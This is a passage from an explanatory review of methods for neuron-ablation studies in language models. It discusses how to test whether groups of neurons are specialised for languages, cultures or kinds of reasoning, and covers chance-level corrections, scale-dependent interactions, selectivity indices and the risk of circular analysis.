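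Every question came with a slightly altered twin that has a different answer. For "132 − 129 =", the twin was "130 − 129 =". To find the neurons that mattered for a task, Han and colleagues gave each neuron a score:

attribution = (activation on the question − activation on its twin) × gradient

The gradient measures how much a small change in the neuron's activation would shift the model towards the right answer. A neuron therefore scores highly only if it responds to the difference between the twins and affects the answer. The top 0.1% for each task was between 1,311 and 2,523 neurons, depending on the model. Ablation replaced each of these neurons' activations with its activation on the twin question. In the one model where both methods were compared, setting neurons to zero did less damage but gave the same pattern.

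They left out the diagonal, because removing neurons chosen for their effect on a task will almost inevitably harm that task, which left 46 × 45 = 2,070 pairs of different tasks. A loss within a domain therefore means that neurons found with one task, such as addition, also mattered for another, such as predicting what a piece of code prints. This is a harder test than the usual target score, because neurons that affect the task used to choose them may not affect other tasks.

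The table breaks down the average losses of 25.9 points within domains and 2.5 points across them, and gives p-values for comparing the cross-domain losses with the within-domain loss.

| Domain | Δ within the domain | Δ on other domains' tasks without this domain's neurons | Δ on this domain's tasks without other domains' neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal reasoning | −32.0 | −3.0 (p < 0.0001) | −1.9 (p < 0.0001) |
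| Language | −20.4 | −0.5 (p = 0.006) | −0.4 (p = 0.007) |
| Physical reasoning | −16.0 | −4.1 (p = 0.021) | −4.2 (p = 0.027) |
| Social reasoning | −7.9 | −2.0 (p = 0.074) | −3.7 (p = 0.146) |

Like any overall score, the average of 25.9 gives more weight to larger groups. Formal reasoning has the most tasks, so it supplies 380 of the 580 pairs within domains, and it also has the largest losses. Giving each domain equal weight lowers the average to 19.1, which is still far above the losses across domains but better represents the physical and social tasks.

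Han and colleagues calculated the p-values with a permutation test because the 2,070 results are not independent. Every task appears in 90 of them, and treating them as independent would make almost any difference look significant. The test shuffled the domain labels among the tasks 10,000 times and recalculated the difference between the losses within and across domains each time. The p-value is the proportion of shuffles that produced a difference at least as large as the real one. It was below 0.0001 for all domains together, and also for each of the six models separately.

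The result for social reasoning was not significant at the usual 0.05 level in either direction. Labels assigned at random would produce a difference as large as the one in its row about one time in 14, and as large as the one in its column about one time in seven. The effect is small and there are only nine social tasks, so the test could easily have missed real specialisation. Still, the claim that social reasoning has its own neurons has much weaker support than the claims about formal reasoning and language.

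The clearest result is for language. Removing neurons found with language tasks barely affected reasoning, and vice versa. The double dissociation holds along both the rows and the columns, so neither greater difficulty nor a shared resource explains it well.

Similar wording is a more serious alternative explanation, especially for physical reasoning. Seven of the nine physical tasks use the same prompt format with two solved examples, so neurons that process this format could be mistaken for neurons for physical reasoning. Han and colleagues checked for a related problem by sorting the tasks into four clusters, first by how many important neurons they shared and then by how similar their prompts were. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match with the four domains, the clusters based on neurons scored 0.78, while those based on the best of four measures of prompt similarity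 scored 0.39.

They also repeated the neuron analysis on GPT-2, which fails almost all the reasoning tasks. GPT-2 showed the division between language and reasoning but not the divisions between kinds of reasoning. If the wording alone had created these divisions, they should probably have appeared in GPT-2 too. Both checks measure which neurons the tasks share. Neither repeats the ablations with the format held constant, so some of the 16-point loss on physical tasks may still come from the format.

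### Culture and language in the same column

If the columns of a matrix differ in more than one way, a clear diagonal does not establish what the neurons do. Namazifard and Galke (2025), in *Isolating Culture Neurons in Multilingual Large Language Models*, looked for neurons specific to six cultures, which they paired with English, German, Danish, Chinese, Russian and Persian. They collected 85.2 million tokens of proverbs, survey answers, social norms, literature and other cultural material, and chose neurons that were active mainly on material from one or a few cultures.

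A neuron chosen this way might simply respond to Persian text. Namazifard and Galke therefore applied the same method to Wikipedia articles to find language neurons, and removed these from the culture groups. On average, 56.7% of the culture neurons remained, and they call these "pure" culture neurons. They then set each group to zero and measured the change in perplexity on held-out text from all six cultures.

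In all four models tested, perplexity rose mainly on the diagonal and changed little elsewhere. Removing equally large groups of random neurons from Llama-3.1-8B had almost no effect. In the same model, removing only the pure culture neurons had 76.3% of the effect of removing all the culture neurons.

These results are good evidence that the groups are specialised, but they could be specialised for language rather than culture. The Persian column differs from the German one in both, so a group that served only the Persian language would produce the same diagonal. Subtracting the language neurons helps, but the method labels only the most selective 1% of neurons as language neurons, and slightly less selective ones could remain in the culture groups. A stronger test would add columns that separate culture from language, such as English texts about Iranian customs and Persian texts about chemistry.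 Pure culture neurons should matter for texts about the customs in either language, but not for the chemistry texts.

Perplexity also makes the rows harder to read, because the same increase in loss raises perplexity more on text that was harder to predict before the ablation. Comparisons within a column avoid this problem, because every row starts from the same perplexity.

### Languages separate more clearly than school subjects

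In *Decodable but Not Detachable*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2026) tested three models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. They built one matrix for English, Spanish, Chinese and computer code, and another for four groups of school subjects. For each domain, they removed the 2% of neurons whose activity was most concentrated on it, then subtracted the damage caused by removing the same number of random neurons. They excluded the 0.1% of neurons that were most active across all domains, because removing them harms performance in every domain.

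The matrix for languages and code is almost diagonal. Removing a domain's neurons raised the loss on that domain by an average of 1.82, 2.19 and 3.37 in the three models, while the average change on the other domains was at most 0.06 in either direction. Removing Mistral-7B's Chinese neurons raised its loss by 8.58 on Chinese text and by 0.013 on English text. An increase of 8.58 means that the typical probability of the right token fell by a factor of about 5,300.

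The pattern was much less distinct for school subjects, which were quantitative reasoning, biomedicine, humanities and social sciences, and elementary science. Removing a subject's neurons lowered the models' scores by an average of 12 to 18 points on that subject and 3 to 8 points on the others. Removing the elementary-science neurons harmed all four subjects, and removing any of the other three groups did similar damage to its own subject and to the others. Yet a simple classifier could identify a question's subject from the models' activations more than 85% of the time. The models therefore clearly represent the subject, but Armstrong and colleagues did not find separate neurons that the models need for each one.

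They conclude that specialised groups form only where the training data divides into distinct kinds of token, such as Chinese and English. The results of Han and colleagues count against so strict a rule. Their language, physical and social tasks all consist mostly of ordinary English sentences, yet the language neurons were the most selective.

The two studies may disagree less than they seem to. Armstrong and colleagues grouped questions by school subject, and questions on different subjects can require the same kind of thinking. Han and colleagues grouped tasks by the kind of thinking, and their models were much larger. Perhaps most importantly, Armstrong and colleagues chose neurons by activity, which can miss the neurons a model needs, as Le and Li found with Vietnamese. The missing diagonal is therefore a result about the most subject-selective neurons, and a search based on each neuron's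 effect on the answers might still find specialised ones.

Han and colleagues cite two other studies that also found less complete separation. A 2026 study by Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle found only some separation between formal language tasks, such as grammar, and functional ones, such as reasoning and recalling facts. Han and colleagues object that the functional category combines several abilities. If these rely on different neurons, a matrix with a single functional column would average their effects and could hide quite specific damage. A 2025 study by AlKhamissi and colleagues found neurons necessary for language tasks but had mixed results when it looked for similar groups for reasoning.

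A matrix can also make neurons look more specialised than they are if it lacks a column for another task they serve. The code neurons of Armstrong and colleagues seemed to serve only code when the other columns were English, Spanish and Chinese. But when the researchers added 150 mathematical word problems written in English, removing the code neurons lowered accuracy on them by 16 to 24 points more than removing random neurons did. In the smallest model, part of this gap arose because removing random neurons happened to raise the score, but removing the code neurons still lowered accuracy from 30.7% to 18.7%. In two of the three models, removing the English neurons made little difference to accuracy on these problems.

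## Floors, chance levels and selectivity indices

A 10-point loss in one column of an ablation matrix often isn't equivalent to a 10-point loss in another, because the two tests have different starting scores and different sensitivity to the same damage. Comparing the columns directly can therefore make an ablation that harms every ability equally look selective, or hide real selectivity.

### Floors, ceilings and guessing

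A model that guesses on four-choice questions gets about 25% of them right. If the intact model scores 30% on such a test, it has only about 5 points to lose, however much it depends on the ablated neurons. If it scores 65%, it has about 40 points to lose. The Location questions in the semantic-role study were an extreme case, because no intact model answered more than one of them correctly.

Ceilings can hide damage too. If ablation cuts the probability a model gives the right answer from 99% to 60%, the model still picks that answer and its accuracy doesn't change. The loss on the right answer would show the damage.

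The usual correction for guessing assumes that the model either knows an answer or picks one at random. If it knows a fraction k of the answers and the chance level is c, its score is

S = k + (1 − k) · c, so k = (S − c) / (1 − c)

If a model guesses at random whenever it can't work out the answer, a score of 40% on a four-choice test means that it can answer 20% of the questions without guessing. If ablation lowers the score to 32.5%, that share falls to 10%, a loss of half. On a test with free-form answers, where guessing almost never works, the same fall in score would be a loss of less than a fifth. The assumption of random guessing is crude, since models often have partial knowledge and an ablated model can do worse than guessing, for example by giving unusable answers. But it is usually more accurate than treating 0% as the floor of a multiple-choice test.

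### Tests that register damage differently

Psychologists met this problem when trying to find out which mental abilities schizophrenia impairs most. Patients did worse than healthy people on almost every task, so researchers looked for tasks on which patients did especially badly. Chapman and Chapman (1984), in *This Week's Citation Classic*, recall coming to suspect that many of these "specific" deficits were really general ones. People with a general deficit fall furthest behind on the tests with the greatest reliability and spread of scores, which tend to be tests of medium difficulty. Chapman and Chapman concluded that a surprisingly large number of published findings were artefacts of this kind, and warned that studies of brain damage faced the same risk.

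A simple calculation shows how large the effect can be. Suppose an ablation lowers the log-odds that a language model knows an answer by exactly 1 on every question, so that it is not selective on that scale. The results below are for five four-choice tests that differ only in difficulty.

| Answers known before | Score before | Score after | Δ | Share of above-chance score lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
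| 95% | 96.3% | 90.6% | −5.6 | 8% |
| 80% | 85.0% | 69.7% | −15.3 | 26% |
| 50% | 62.5% | 45.2% | −17.3 | 46% |
| 20% | 40.0% | 31.3% | −8.7 | 58% |
| 5% | 28.8% | 26.4% | −2.3 | 62% |

The test of medium difficulty loses more than seven times as many points as the hardest one. Correcting for chance still leaves the losses unequal, but makes the hardest test look the most damaged.

Adding a control task does not necessarily solve the problem. Baron and Treiman (1980), in *Some problems in the study of differences in cognitive processes*, note that a group can fall further behind on the main task than on the control task merely because the main task is better at detecting real differences, that is, has more discriminating power. Chapman and Chapman proposed matching the tests for difficulty and reliability. In an ablation study, this would mean choosing off-target questions with the same number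 of answer options as the target questions and about the same score before ablation.

### Interactions that depend on the scale

In statistics, two factors interact if the effect of one depends on the other. Functional specialisation is an interaction in this sense, because it means that the effect of an ablation depends on the type of question. Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, showed that changing the scale can make some interactions disappear.

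Loftus imagined an experiment in which people recall something after 5 or 20 seconds, under two conditions. The probability of recall falls more in one condition, but this doesn't show that the memories themselves decay faster there, because nobody knows exactly how the quality of a memory translates into a probability of recall. Loftus drew four possible curves relating the two. With two of them, memories decayed faster in the condition where recall had fallen more. With the third, they decayed equally fast in both conditions, and with the fourth, they decayed faster in the other condition.

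The same thing can happen with speed and travel time. *On the interpretation of removable interactions* (Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues, 2011) gives the example of a 100 km drive. Speeding up from 40 to 50 km/h saves 30 minutes, but speeding up by the same amount from 60 to 70 km/h saves only about 14 minutes.

Suppose removing a group of neurons lowers a model's score on dates from 60% to 45% and on names from 97% to 88%. Dates lose 15 points and names lose only 9, which suggests the neurons are specialised for dates. But the odds of a right answer fall 1.8-fold on dates and 4.4-fold on names, which suggests they are specialised for names. Both scales are valid, and we can't tell from the scores alone which is closer to what happened inside the model.

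Some interactions remain under any change of scale that keeps higher scores higher. Loftus calls these crossover interactions, and they require the order of two conditions to reverse. The double dissociation between the date and place neurons is one, because ablating the date neurons does more damage to date questions than ablating the place neurons does, and the reverse is true for place questions. No such rescaling can remove this interaction, even if dates and places need different scales, because each comparison is within one column of the matrix.

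A single ablation can also pass a weaker version of this test. In the first date example, the score fell from 80% to 50% on dates and from 70% to 69% on other questions. The range from 50 to 80 contains the range from 69 to 70, so any rescaling that treats both kinds of question alike will show a larger loss on dates. This reasoning doesn't apply when dates fall from 60% to 45% and names from 97% to 88%, because those ranges don't overlap.

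Crossover interactions may be rare in practice. Wagenmakers and colleagues examined 66 significant interactions published in the journal *Psychology and Aging* in 2008 and classified only four as clearly impossible to remove. They classified many others as borderline because one factor seemed to have no effect in one condition. These borderline results depend on the evidence for no effect, which is weak if the test was too hard or too easy to detect one. The same applies to a claim that removing a group of neurons did not affect arithmetic.

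They also observe that if people eventually forget almost everything, those who start with the most must lose the most. Similarly, if a large ablation reduces a model to guessing on every test, the model loses the most points on the test where it had scored furthest above chance.

### Keeping only the questions the model first got right

One way to avoid a floor is to test only questions that the intact model answers correctly, so that every subset starts at 100%. The score can then only go down, because the test excludes all the questions on which the ablated model could improve, so every changed answer counts as damage.

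*Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) shows how many answers can change from wrong to right after ablation. It compared methods of finding language neurons on Belebele, a four-choice reading test with parallel versions in many languages. One method, LAPE, picks neurons that are active mostly on one or two languages. The researchers ablated the LAPE neurons of Llama-3.1-8B for each of seven languages in turn and tested the model on the other six. Of the 37,800 answers in those other languages, 409 went from right to wrong and 381 from wrong to right, a net loss of 0.07 percentage points. If the researchers had scored only the questions that the model got right before ablation, they would have counted the 409 losses but none of the gains, and reported that accuracy fell by about 2.3%.

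This bias is worse for subsets with low baselines, where a larger share of the right answers are lucky guesses. Suppose a model scores 37.2% on a Vietnamese test and 45.8% on an English one, both with four options. If it guesses at random whenever it doesn't know the answer, guesses make up 56% of its right answers in Vietnamese and 39% in English. Suppose an ablation destroys no knowledge but makes the model guess again on the questions it doesn't know. On the questions it got right before the ablation, accuracy falls by 42 percentage points in Vietnamese and 30 in English. The ablation looks damaging, and more so for Vietnamese, although the expected scores on the full tests haven't changed.

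### Four selectivity indices

Researchers often summarise an ablation's selectivity with one number. The formulas are easier to read when drops in score are positive, so let d_T = −Δ_target and d_O = −Δ_off. S_T is the target score before ablation and c_T is the chance level on the target subset.

- Difference: d_T − d_O
- Ratio: d_T / d_O
- Share of above-chance performance lost: d_T / (S_T − c_T), to compare with the same share for the off-target examples
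- LangSpec-F1: 2PR / (P + R), where P = d_T / (d_T + the largest loss on any other language) and R = d_T / S_T

Le and Li introduced LangSpec-F1 with CRANE, their method for finding language neurons. They call P precision and R recall, by analogy with the ordinary F1 score. They count any improvement as a loss of zero.

These indices behave very differently when an ablation barely affects the off-target examples. In this table, the target score always falls from 50% to 40% on a four-choice test, and there is only one other language.

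| Off-target loss | Difference | Ratio | Share of target lost | LangSpec-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 8 | 5 | 40% | 0.32 |
| 0.1 points | 9.9 | 100 | 40% | 0.33 |
| 0 | 10 | undefined | 40% | 0.33 |
| −0.1 points (a gain) | 10.1 | −100 | 40% | 0.33 |

The ratio is unstable when an ablation is most selective, because the off-target loss increase it divides by is then close to zero. Armstrong and colleagues report ratios of up to 595 to 1 for their language and code neurons. The highest was for Mistral-7B, where the average loss increased by 3.37 on the target domains and by 0.006 on the others. An off-target increase of 0.012 would still be negligible, but it would halve the ratio. In the other two models, the average off-target loss fell slightly, so the ratio would be negative if its sign were kept. The matrices are strong evidence of specialisation, and the ratio adds almost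 nothing to that evidence.

Dividing the target loss by the off-target loss can also rank groups badly. When *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* ablated the neurons chosen by its own method in SmolLM3-3B, Belebele scores fell by 5.56 points on the target language and 0.15 on the others. Ablating the neurons chosen by an older method lowered scores by 1.25 and about 0.01 points. The ratio is below 40 for the first method and above 100 for the second, although the second did less than a quarter as much damage to the target language. The second ratio is higher because the off-target loss was so small, a net three answers out of 37,800.

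The share of above-chance performance lost becomes unstable when the score before ablation is close to chance, because the denominator is then small. The difference has no denominator, so it avoids this instability, but it has all the problems of comparing points.

LangSpec-F1 avoids extreme values, since P can't exceed 1. But it measures the loss against a floor of 0%, even on multiple-choice tests, and it combines how selective an ablation is (P) with how much damage it does (R). A perfectly selective ablation that removes 20% of the target score gets 0.33. An ablation that reduced every language's score to zero from the same baseline would get 0.67, because P would be 0.5 and R would be 1.

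### LAPE and CRANE

LAPE stands for language activation probability entropy. Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Specific Neurons*, feed a model text in several languages and record how often each neuron's activation is above zero in each language. They divide these frequencies by their sum, so that they add up to 1, and calculate the entropy

LAPE = −Σ p_k log p_k

where p_k is the result for language k. With seven languages, the entropy is 1.95 for a neuron that is active equally often in all of them and 0 for one that is active in only one. Tang and colleagues take the 1% of neurons with the lowest entropy, leaving out those that are rarely active in any language.

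They ablated these neurons in LLaMA-2 70B and asked GPT-4 to rate the model's answers in six languages from 1 to 10. Removing the Vietnamese neurons lowered the Vietnamese rating by 0.96, from 3.70 to 2.74. But it lowered the Spanish rating by 1.02 and the French by 1.00, so by this comparison the neurons don't look specialised for Vietnamese. Comparing the ablations within each language gives clearer evidence. In all six languages, the rating was lowest when the model lost the neurons for that language. This crossover pattern supports specialisation whatever the right scale is.

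LAPE was also the activity-based method that Le and Li compared with CRANE, which selects neurons by their estimated contribution to the output. Removing LAPE's Vietnamese neurons from LLaMA2-7B did not lower its Vietnamese score, and removing the English and Chinese neurons lowered the scores in those languages by only 0.03 and 0.6 points. Removing LAPE neurons had a larger effect in the Llama-3.1-8B experiment on Belebele, where it lowered scores on the target language by an average of 2.75 points.

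### Did the English set serve English?

Le and Li tested English with exam questions from MMLU, Chinese with exam questions from C-Eval, and Vietnamese with questions about short passages from Belebele. Every question has four options. The table shows the results of removing the set that CRANE had selected for English.

| Test | Before | After | Δ | Share of original score lost | Share of above-chance score lost |
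|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (English) | 45.8% | 34.8% | −11.0 | 24% | 53% |
| C-Eval (Chinese) | 34.7% | 28.0% | −6.7 | 19% | 69% |
| Belebele (Vietnamese) | 37.2% | 28.1% | −9.1 | 24% | 75% |

The model's score fell by the most points in English, as it should have if these were English neurons. But its English score also started the furthest above chance, at 20.8 points, compared with 9.7 in Chinese and 12.2 in Vietnamese. As a share of above-chance performance, the drop was smallest in English.

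The corrected shares are uncertain because Belebele has only 900 questions per language, which gives each score a standard error of about 1.5 points. Dividing by a margin of 12.2 points magnifies this error, so the Vietnamese share has a standard error of roughly 13 percentage points. The data therefore don't establish that the English set matters more for Vietnamese, but they do undermine the claim that it matters more for English, because that claim depends on measuring the effect in points.

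Comparing sets within a column avoids having to choose a scale, but it still doesn't show that the English set is specialised. MMLU fell to 34.8% without the English neurons and to 35.2% without the Vietnamese ones, so the two sets were about equally important for English.

The columns differ in subject matter and format as well as language, so a set of neurons that matters more for Belebele than for MMLU could serve either Vietnamese or reading comprehension. Le and Li could have avoided this by using Belebele for all three languages. *The Belebele Benchmark* (2023) describes 900 questions that appear in 122 language variants and were designed to be equally challenging in each. A shared test holds the task constant, but it doesn't equalise the baselines, because a model can still be much better at some languages than others.

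### What LangSpec-F1 rewards

The English set got a LangSpec-F1 of 0.333 on these tests. If an ablation had instead reduced the model to guessing in all three languages, English would have lost 20.8 points and Vietnamese 12.2, giving a LangSpec-F1 of 0.53. By this index, destroying the model's abilities in every language would have been better evidence of English neurons than Le and Li's result.

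The index also compresses the top of the scale. A perfect Vietnamese set, which lowered Vietnamese to the guessing level of 25% and left the other languages unchanged, would have scored 0.49. The real Vietnamese set scored 0.475, although it also lowered English by 10.6 points. It came this close because it pushed Vietnamese below the guessing level, to 22.3%, and LangSpec-F1 counts the extra drop as evidence of specialisation. That extra drop may be due to chance, or the damaged model may have begun to favour one answer option.

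A set can also get a respectable score when removing it harms a non-target language most. Le and Li transferred the sets to LLaMA2-7B-Chat, the conversational version of the same model, and had GPT-4o rate its written answers from 1 to 10. Removing the English set lowered the English rating by 2.04, the Chinese by 2.39 and the Vietnamese by 3.77. English lost the least, both in points and as a share of its distance from the minimum rating of 1. LangSpec-F1 was still 0.296, not much below the 0.333 on the multiple-choice tests. P was 0.35, below the 0.5 that means the target and the worst-hit other language lose equally, but no fixed value of LangSpec-F1 corresponds to that point, where selectivity disappears.

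Random neurons provide a reference point, and for Chinese they beat CRANE.

| Set removed from LLaMA2-7B | English | Chinese | Vietnamese | LangSpec-F1 for Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRANE's Chinese set | −2.1 | −1.6 | −3.8 | 0.078 |
| Random set of the same size | −2.0 | −3.1 | −1.2 | 0.153 |

Ablating the random set lowered the Chinese score twice as much as ablating CRANE's Chinese set, which lowered the Vietnamese score most. A single random set may be unrepresentative, so this doesn't show that random selection is better, but these scores don't support the claim that CRANE found Chinese neurons. The ratings of the same model's written answers are more favourable. On those, CRANE's Chinese set scored 0.458 and the random set 0.142, and ablating CRANE's set lowered the ratings for Chinese more than for either of the other languages. The ratings probably come from only 70 questions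 per language, since every average is a multiple of 1/70, and Le and Li treat them as supporting evidence.

### The case for the Vietnamese set

The study's best evidence for specialisation is the Vietnamese set's effect on the chat model. Le and Li selected the neurons in the base model and did not reselect them for the chat model.

| Test | Before | After | Δ | Share of above-chance score lost |
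|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belebele (Vietnamese) | 40.7% | 28.7% | −12.0 | 77% |
| MMLU (English) | 47.2% | 44.3% | −2.9 | 13% |
| C-Eval (Chinese) | 34.9% | 32.8% | −2.2 | 22% |

Here both scales give the same result, by wide margins. The Vietnamese score started lower than the English one, so a higher baseline can't explain its larger loss. In the Vietnamese column, removing the English set lowered the score by 7.0 points and removing the Chinese set lowered it by 3.3, both well below 12.0. Removing LAPE's Vietnamese neurons raised the score by 0.7.

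LangSpec-F1 does not reflect how much more selective this result is than the base model's. The index is 0.432 for the chat model and 0.475 for the base model, although the English score fell by only 2.9 points in the chat model, compared with 10.6 in the base model.

It is still not entirely clear what the neurons do. Le and Li used Belebele only for Vietnamese, and in the chat model that test lost the most points whichever CRANE set they removed, so it may simply be more sensitive to damage. The written answers make the languages a little easier to compare, because they use the same kind of question in each one. Removing the Vietnamese set lowered the Vietnamese rating by 2.07, the Chinese by 1.31 and the English by 0.07. But removing the English set lowered the Vietnamese rating by 3.77, so the English set mattered more for writing Vietnamese than the Vietnamese set did. The study supports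 the existence of a set of neurons that the model needs much more for Vietnamese than for English, and somewhat more than for Chinese, but not of an equivalent set for English.

### Reporting more than one scale

Most of these problems are visible only because Le and Li published the raw scores. Readers could not have known from LangSpec-F1 alone that the English set harmed Vietnamese writing more than English writing. A paper that reports a selectivity index should therefore also give the score before and after ablation for every subset, the chance level and the number of questions.

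It should then compare the losses on at least two scales. For multiple-choice tests, it helps to report both the points lost and the share of above-chance performance lost, because points tend to exaggerate damage where the baseline is high and the share tends to do so where it is low. The Vietnamese set in the chat model looks selective on both scales. For the English set, the two scales give conflicting results. Removing it did serious damage in all three languages, with no clear sign that English suffered most.

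## Choosing the neurons, the examples and the control groups

The choice of which neurons to remove, which examples to score and which other neurons to use for comparison can largely determine the result of an ablation test. A poor choice can make neurons look specialised when they are not, or hide real specialisation, and no scale or index will correct the error afterwards.

### Circular analysis

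Suppose a researcher estimates how much each neuron matters for 100 date questions, removes the 40 neurons that matter most, and scores the model on the same 100 questions. The score will almost certainly fall, because the researcher picked the neurons for their effect on those questions. Neuroscientists call this use of the same data for selection and testing "circular analysis" or "double dipping".

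Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues (2009), in *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, showed how misleading it can be to choose spots in the brain and test them on the same data. They scanned people who were looking at pictures of objects and judging either whether the object was animate or whether it was pleasant. They then tried to tell from activity in one brain region which judgement a person was making. They used all the data to find the spots where activity differed between conditions before splitting the data to train and test a classifier. The classifier was right more than 90% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, but it did just as well when random numbers replaced the brain data. When they corrected how they picked the spots, accuracy fell to chance for the judgements, so that effect was false. Accuracy was still about 75% for the kind of object in the picture, so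 that effect was real, though the circular analysis had exaggerated it.

Of 134 brain-imaging papers that five leading journals published in 2008, 57 contained at least one circular analysis. Kriegeskorte and colleagues did not think that the main claims of all 57 were wrong.

Brain scans are noisy, but an ablated model normally gives the same answers every time it is run on the same questions, so the noise in an ablation study comes mainly from the choice of questions. Some neurons matter for a particular set of 100 date questions only because of a name or phrase that happens to appear in them. Ablating those neurons would make no difference to other date questions, so it would be a mistake to conclude that they matter for dates in general.

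If neurons' effects follow bell curves centred on zero, we can calculate how much a circular score exaggerates:

expected effect on new questions = measured effect × V_dates / (V_dates + V_quirks)

V_dates is the variance between neurons in their effect on date questions in general, and V_quirks is the extra variance due to the particular questions used. If the two are equal when 100 questions are used to pick the neurons, those picked for their large effects will have, on average, half the measured effect on new date questions. Using 400 questions instead cuts V_quirks to a quarter, and the average effect on new questions is then 80% of the measured effect.

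Circular analysis, in which the same data are used to select neurons and to test them, can also make neurons look selective when they aren't. Kriegeskorte and colleagues simulated a brain region that was equally active in conditions A and B and inactive in condition D. They located the region by comparing A with D, then compared A with B on the same data. They found a significant difference between A and B in 20 of 100 simulations, where a sound test would find about five. Similarly, suppose a model uses some neurons equally for dates and clock times, and a researcher finds them by comparing date questions with questions about names. The researcher will tend to select neurons that happen to suit those date questions, so if the same questions are used to test the effect of removing the neurons, the removal will seem to harm dates more than clock times.

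### Scoring on new examples and new tasks

The basic remedy is to split the target examples before the search, choose the neurons using one part and score the ablation on the other. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues, 2026) did this for 67 grammatical phenomena in seven models. Each phenomenon had 1,000 pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not, and a model was right if it gave the grammatical sentence a higher probability. The units were the numbers in the residual stream after each layer, not feed-forward neurons. For each phenomenon, the study used 500 pairs to find the 1% of units whose activity differed most between the two kinds of sentence, set those units to zero, and scored the model on the other 500 pairs. Accuracy fell by an average of 7.6 points, compared with 1.7 for random units.

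Individual models differed widely from that average. Gemma lost 20.9 points and Mistral 12.7, while the other five lost an average of 3.9. DeepSeek lost 0.8, less than the seven models' average loss from removing random units.

Kryvosheieva and colleagues also searched each half of the sentences separately. Depending on the phenomenon, the two searches shared 63% to 95% of their units, where random choice would give 1%. When they labelled grammatical sentences at random as "grammatical" or "ungrammatical" and searched again, the overlap was also about 1%. This check is useful before any ablation, because a search that finds different neurons in each half of the data has probably picked up quirks of the examples.

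New examples don't help if they share a quirk with the old ones. A program generated these sentences from templates, so both halves contain the same constructions. If every date question, old or new, begins "In what year", neurons that respond to that phrase will pass a test on the new questions too. A stronger check is to score the ablation on a different task that needs the same function. Han and colleagues did this by leaving out each task's effect on itself. A researcher might pick neurons using questions about historical dates and score them on completing sentences in a diary. A drop in performance on the second task would be good evidence that the neurons serve something the tasks share. If performance didn't drop, the result would be harder to interpret, because the neurons might serve a narrower function or the tasks might have less in common than they seem to.

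### Picking neurons by a contrast of stimuli

Some researchers pick neurons without using the test task. AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2024), in *The LLM Language Network*, borrowed a method that neuroscientists use to find the brain's language areas. They showed each model 240 sentences of 12 words and 240 strings of 12 made-up words, and picked the units whose activity was most reliably higher on the sentences. They then scored ten models on three separate sets of language tests, so they didn't use the same data to choose the units and to test them.

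Removing the selected 0.125% of units, or about 164 of the 131,072 in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, lowered performance by 0.8 standard deviations, while removing random units lowered it by 0.1. With the selected 1% of units removed, Mistral continued "The quick brown fox" with "foxfool foolfool", but with random units removed it still wrote "jumps over the lazy dog".

These units clearly matter, but a contrast picks up everything that differs between the two kinds of stimulus. Sentences have grammar, meaning and familiar words, which made-up strings lack. AlKhamissi and colleagues showed that the units were also less active on equations and computer code, which supports a link with language. But a model that writes "foolfool" would probably fail at arithmetic too, and scores on language tests can't show whether the damage was confined to language.

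The same approach worked less well for reasoning. AlKhamissi and colleagues compared hard with easy arithmetic to find reasoning units, and stories about false beliefs with stories about outdated photographs to find units for understanding other minds. Removing the first set of units did more harm than removing random ones in only three of the ten models, and removing the second set did so in only four.

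*Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues, 2025) repeated these two contrasts on 16 models and added a control group of the least active units. Removing the most active units did not harm performance significantly more than removing either control group on any of the six tests. On one mathematics test, removing the least active units did significantly more harm than removing the most active ones. Removing the arithmetic units also harmed performance on questions about false beliefs more than removing the units picked for false beliefs. One possible reason is that the contrast for false beliefs used only ten stories of each kind, so quirks of individual stories could easily have affected which units were picked.

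### Defining the target subset

The target subset should contain the examples that need the claimed function, and these may not match an existing category. Neurons for recalling when events happened and neurons for counting days on a calendar could both be called "date neurons", but testing them requires different questions.

Kryvosheieva and colleagues give examples of categories that are too narrow and too broad. Subject-verb agreement used many of the same units as other kinds of agreement, such as that between "these" and "books". A researcher who tested only subjects and verbs could mistake general agreement units for units specialised for subject-verb agreement. The phenomena that linguists classify as "quantifiers" shared only about 2% of their units with each other, slightly less than they shared with phenomena in other categories. Treating quantifiers as one target subset would average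 over abilities that the models seem to handle separately.

Researchers should also fix the subset before they see the ablation results. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* (2019) describes a study in which a treatment doesn't change the average activity of a population of neurons. The researchers notice that some neurons became more active and others less, split them by their initial activity, and find a significant difference between the groups. Selecting test questions by the model's initial answers can produce a similar spurious difference. Even an ablation that changes answers at random lowers accuracy on the questions the model first got right, so any subset chosen because the model did well on it will tend to show a loss.

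Wrong labels usually make neurons look less selective than they are. In the 1,000-question test, removing the date neurons lowered the score by 30 points on dates and 1 point elsewhere. Suppose that 20 of the 100 questions labelled as dates are about something else, and that 20 real date questions are among the other 900. The measured changes become

Δ_target = 0.8 × (−30) + 0.2 × (−1) = −24.2

Δ_off = (20 × (−30) + 880 × (−1)) / 900 ≈ −1.6

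and the gap between them shrinks from 29 points to 22.6. Systematic errors are worse, because they change which function the test measures. A program that labelled every question with a number in it as a date question would turn a test for date neurons into a test for number neurons.

*On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs*, the study of neurons for grammatical categories, took unusual care in labelling unfinished sentences with the category of the next word. A language model wrote ten continuations of each sentence, and the researchers kept the sentence only if the original next word and the first word of all ten continuations belonged to the same category. The labels are therefore probably reliable, but the results apply to sentences where the next word's category is obvious.

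### Matching the other examples

The off-target examples should differ from the target examples in the claimed function and in as little else as possible. If the date questions are longer than the others, neurons that help with long inputs will look like date neurons. Differences in word rarity, answer format or difficulty can cause the same mistake. The researcher can reduce these differences by asking different questions about the same text. For example, "The museum opened in Leeds in 1994" can be followed by "When did it open?" or "Where did it open?", which have the same length and format. The researcher still has to check that the intact model answers both kinds of question about equally well.

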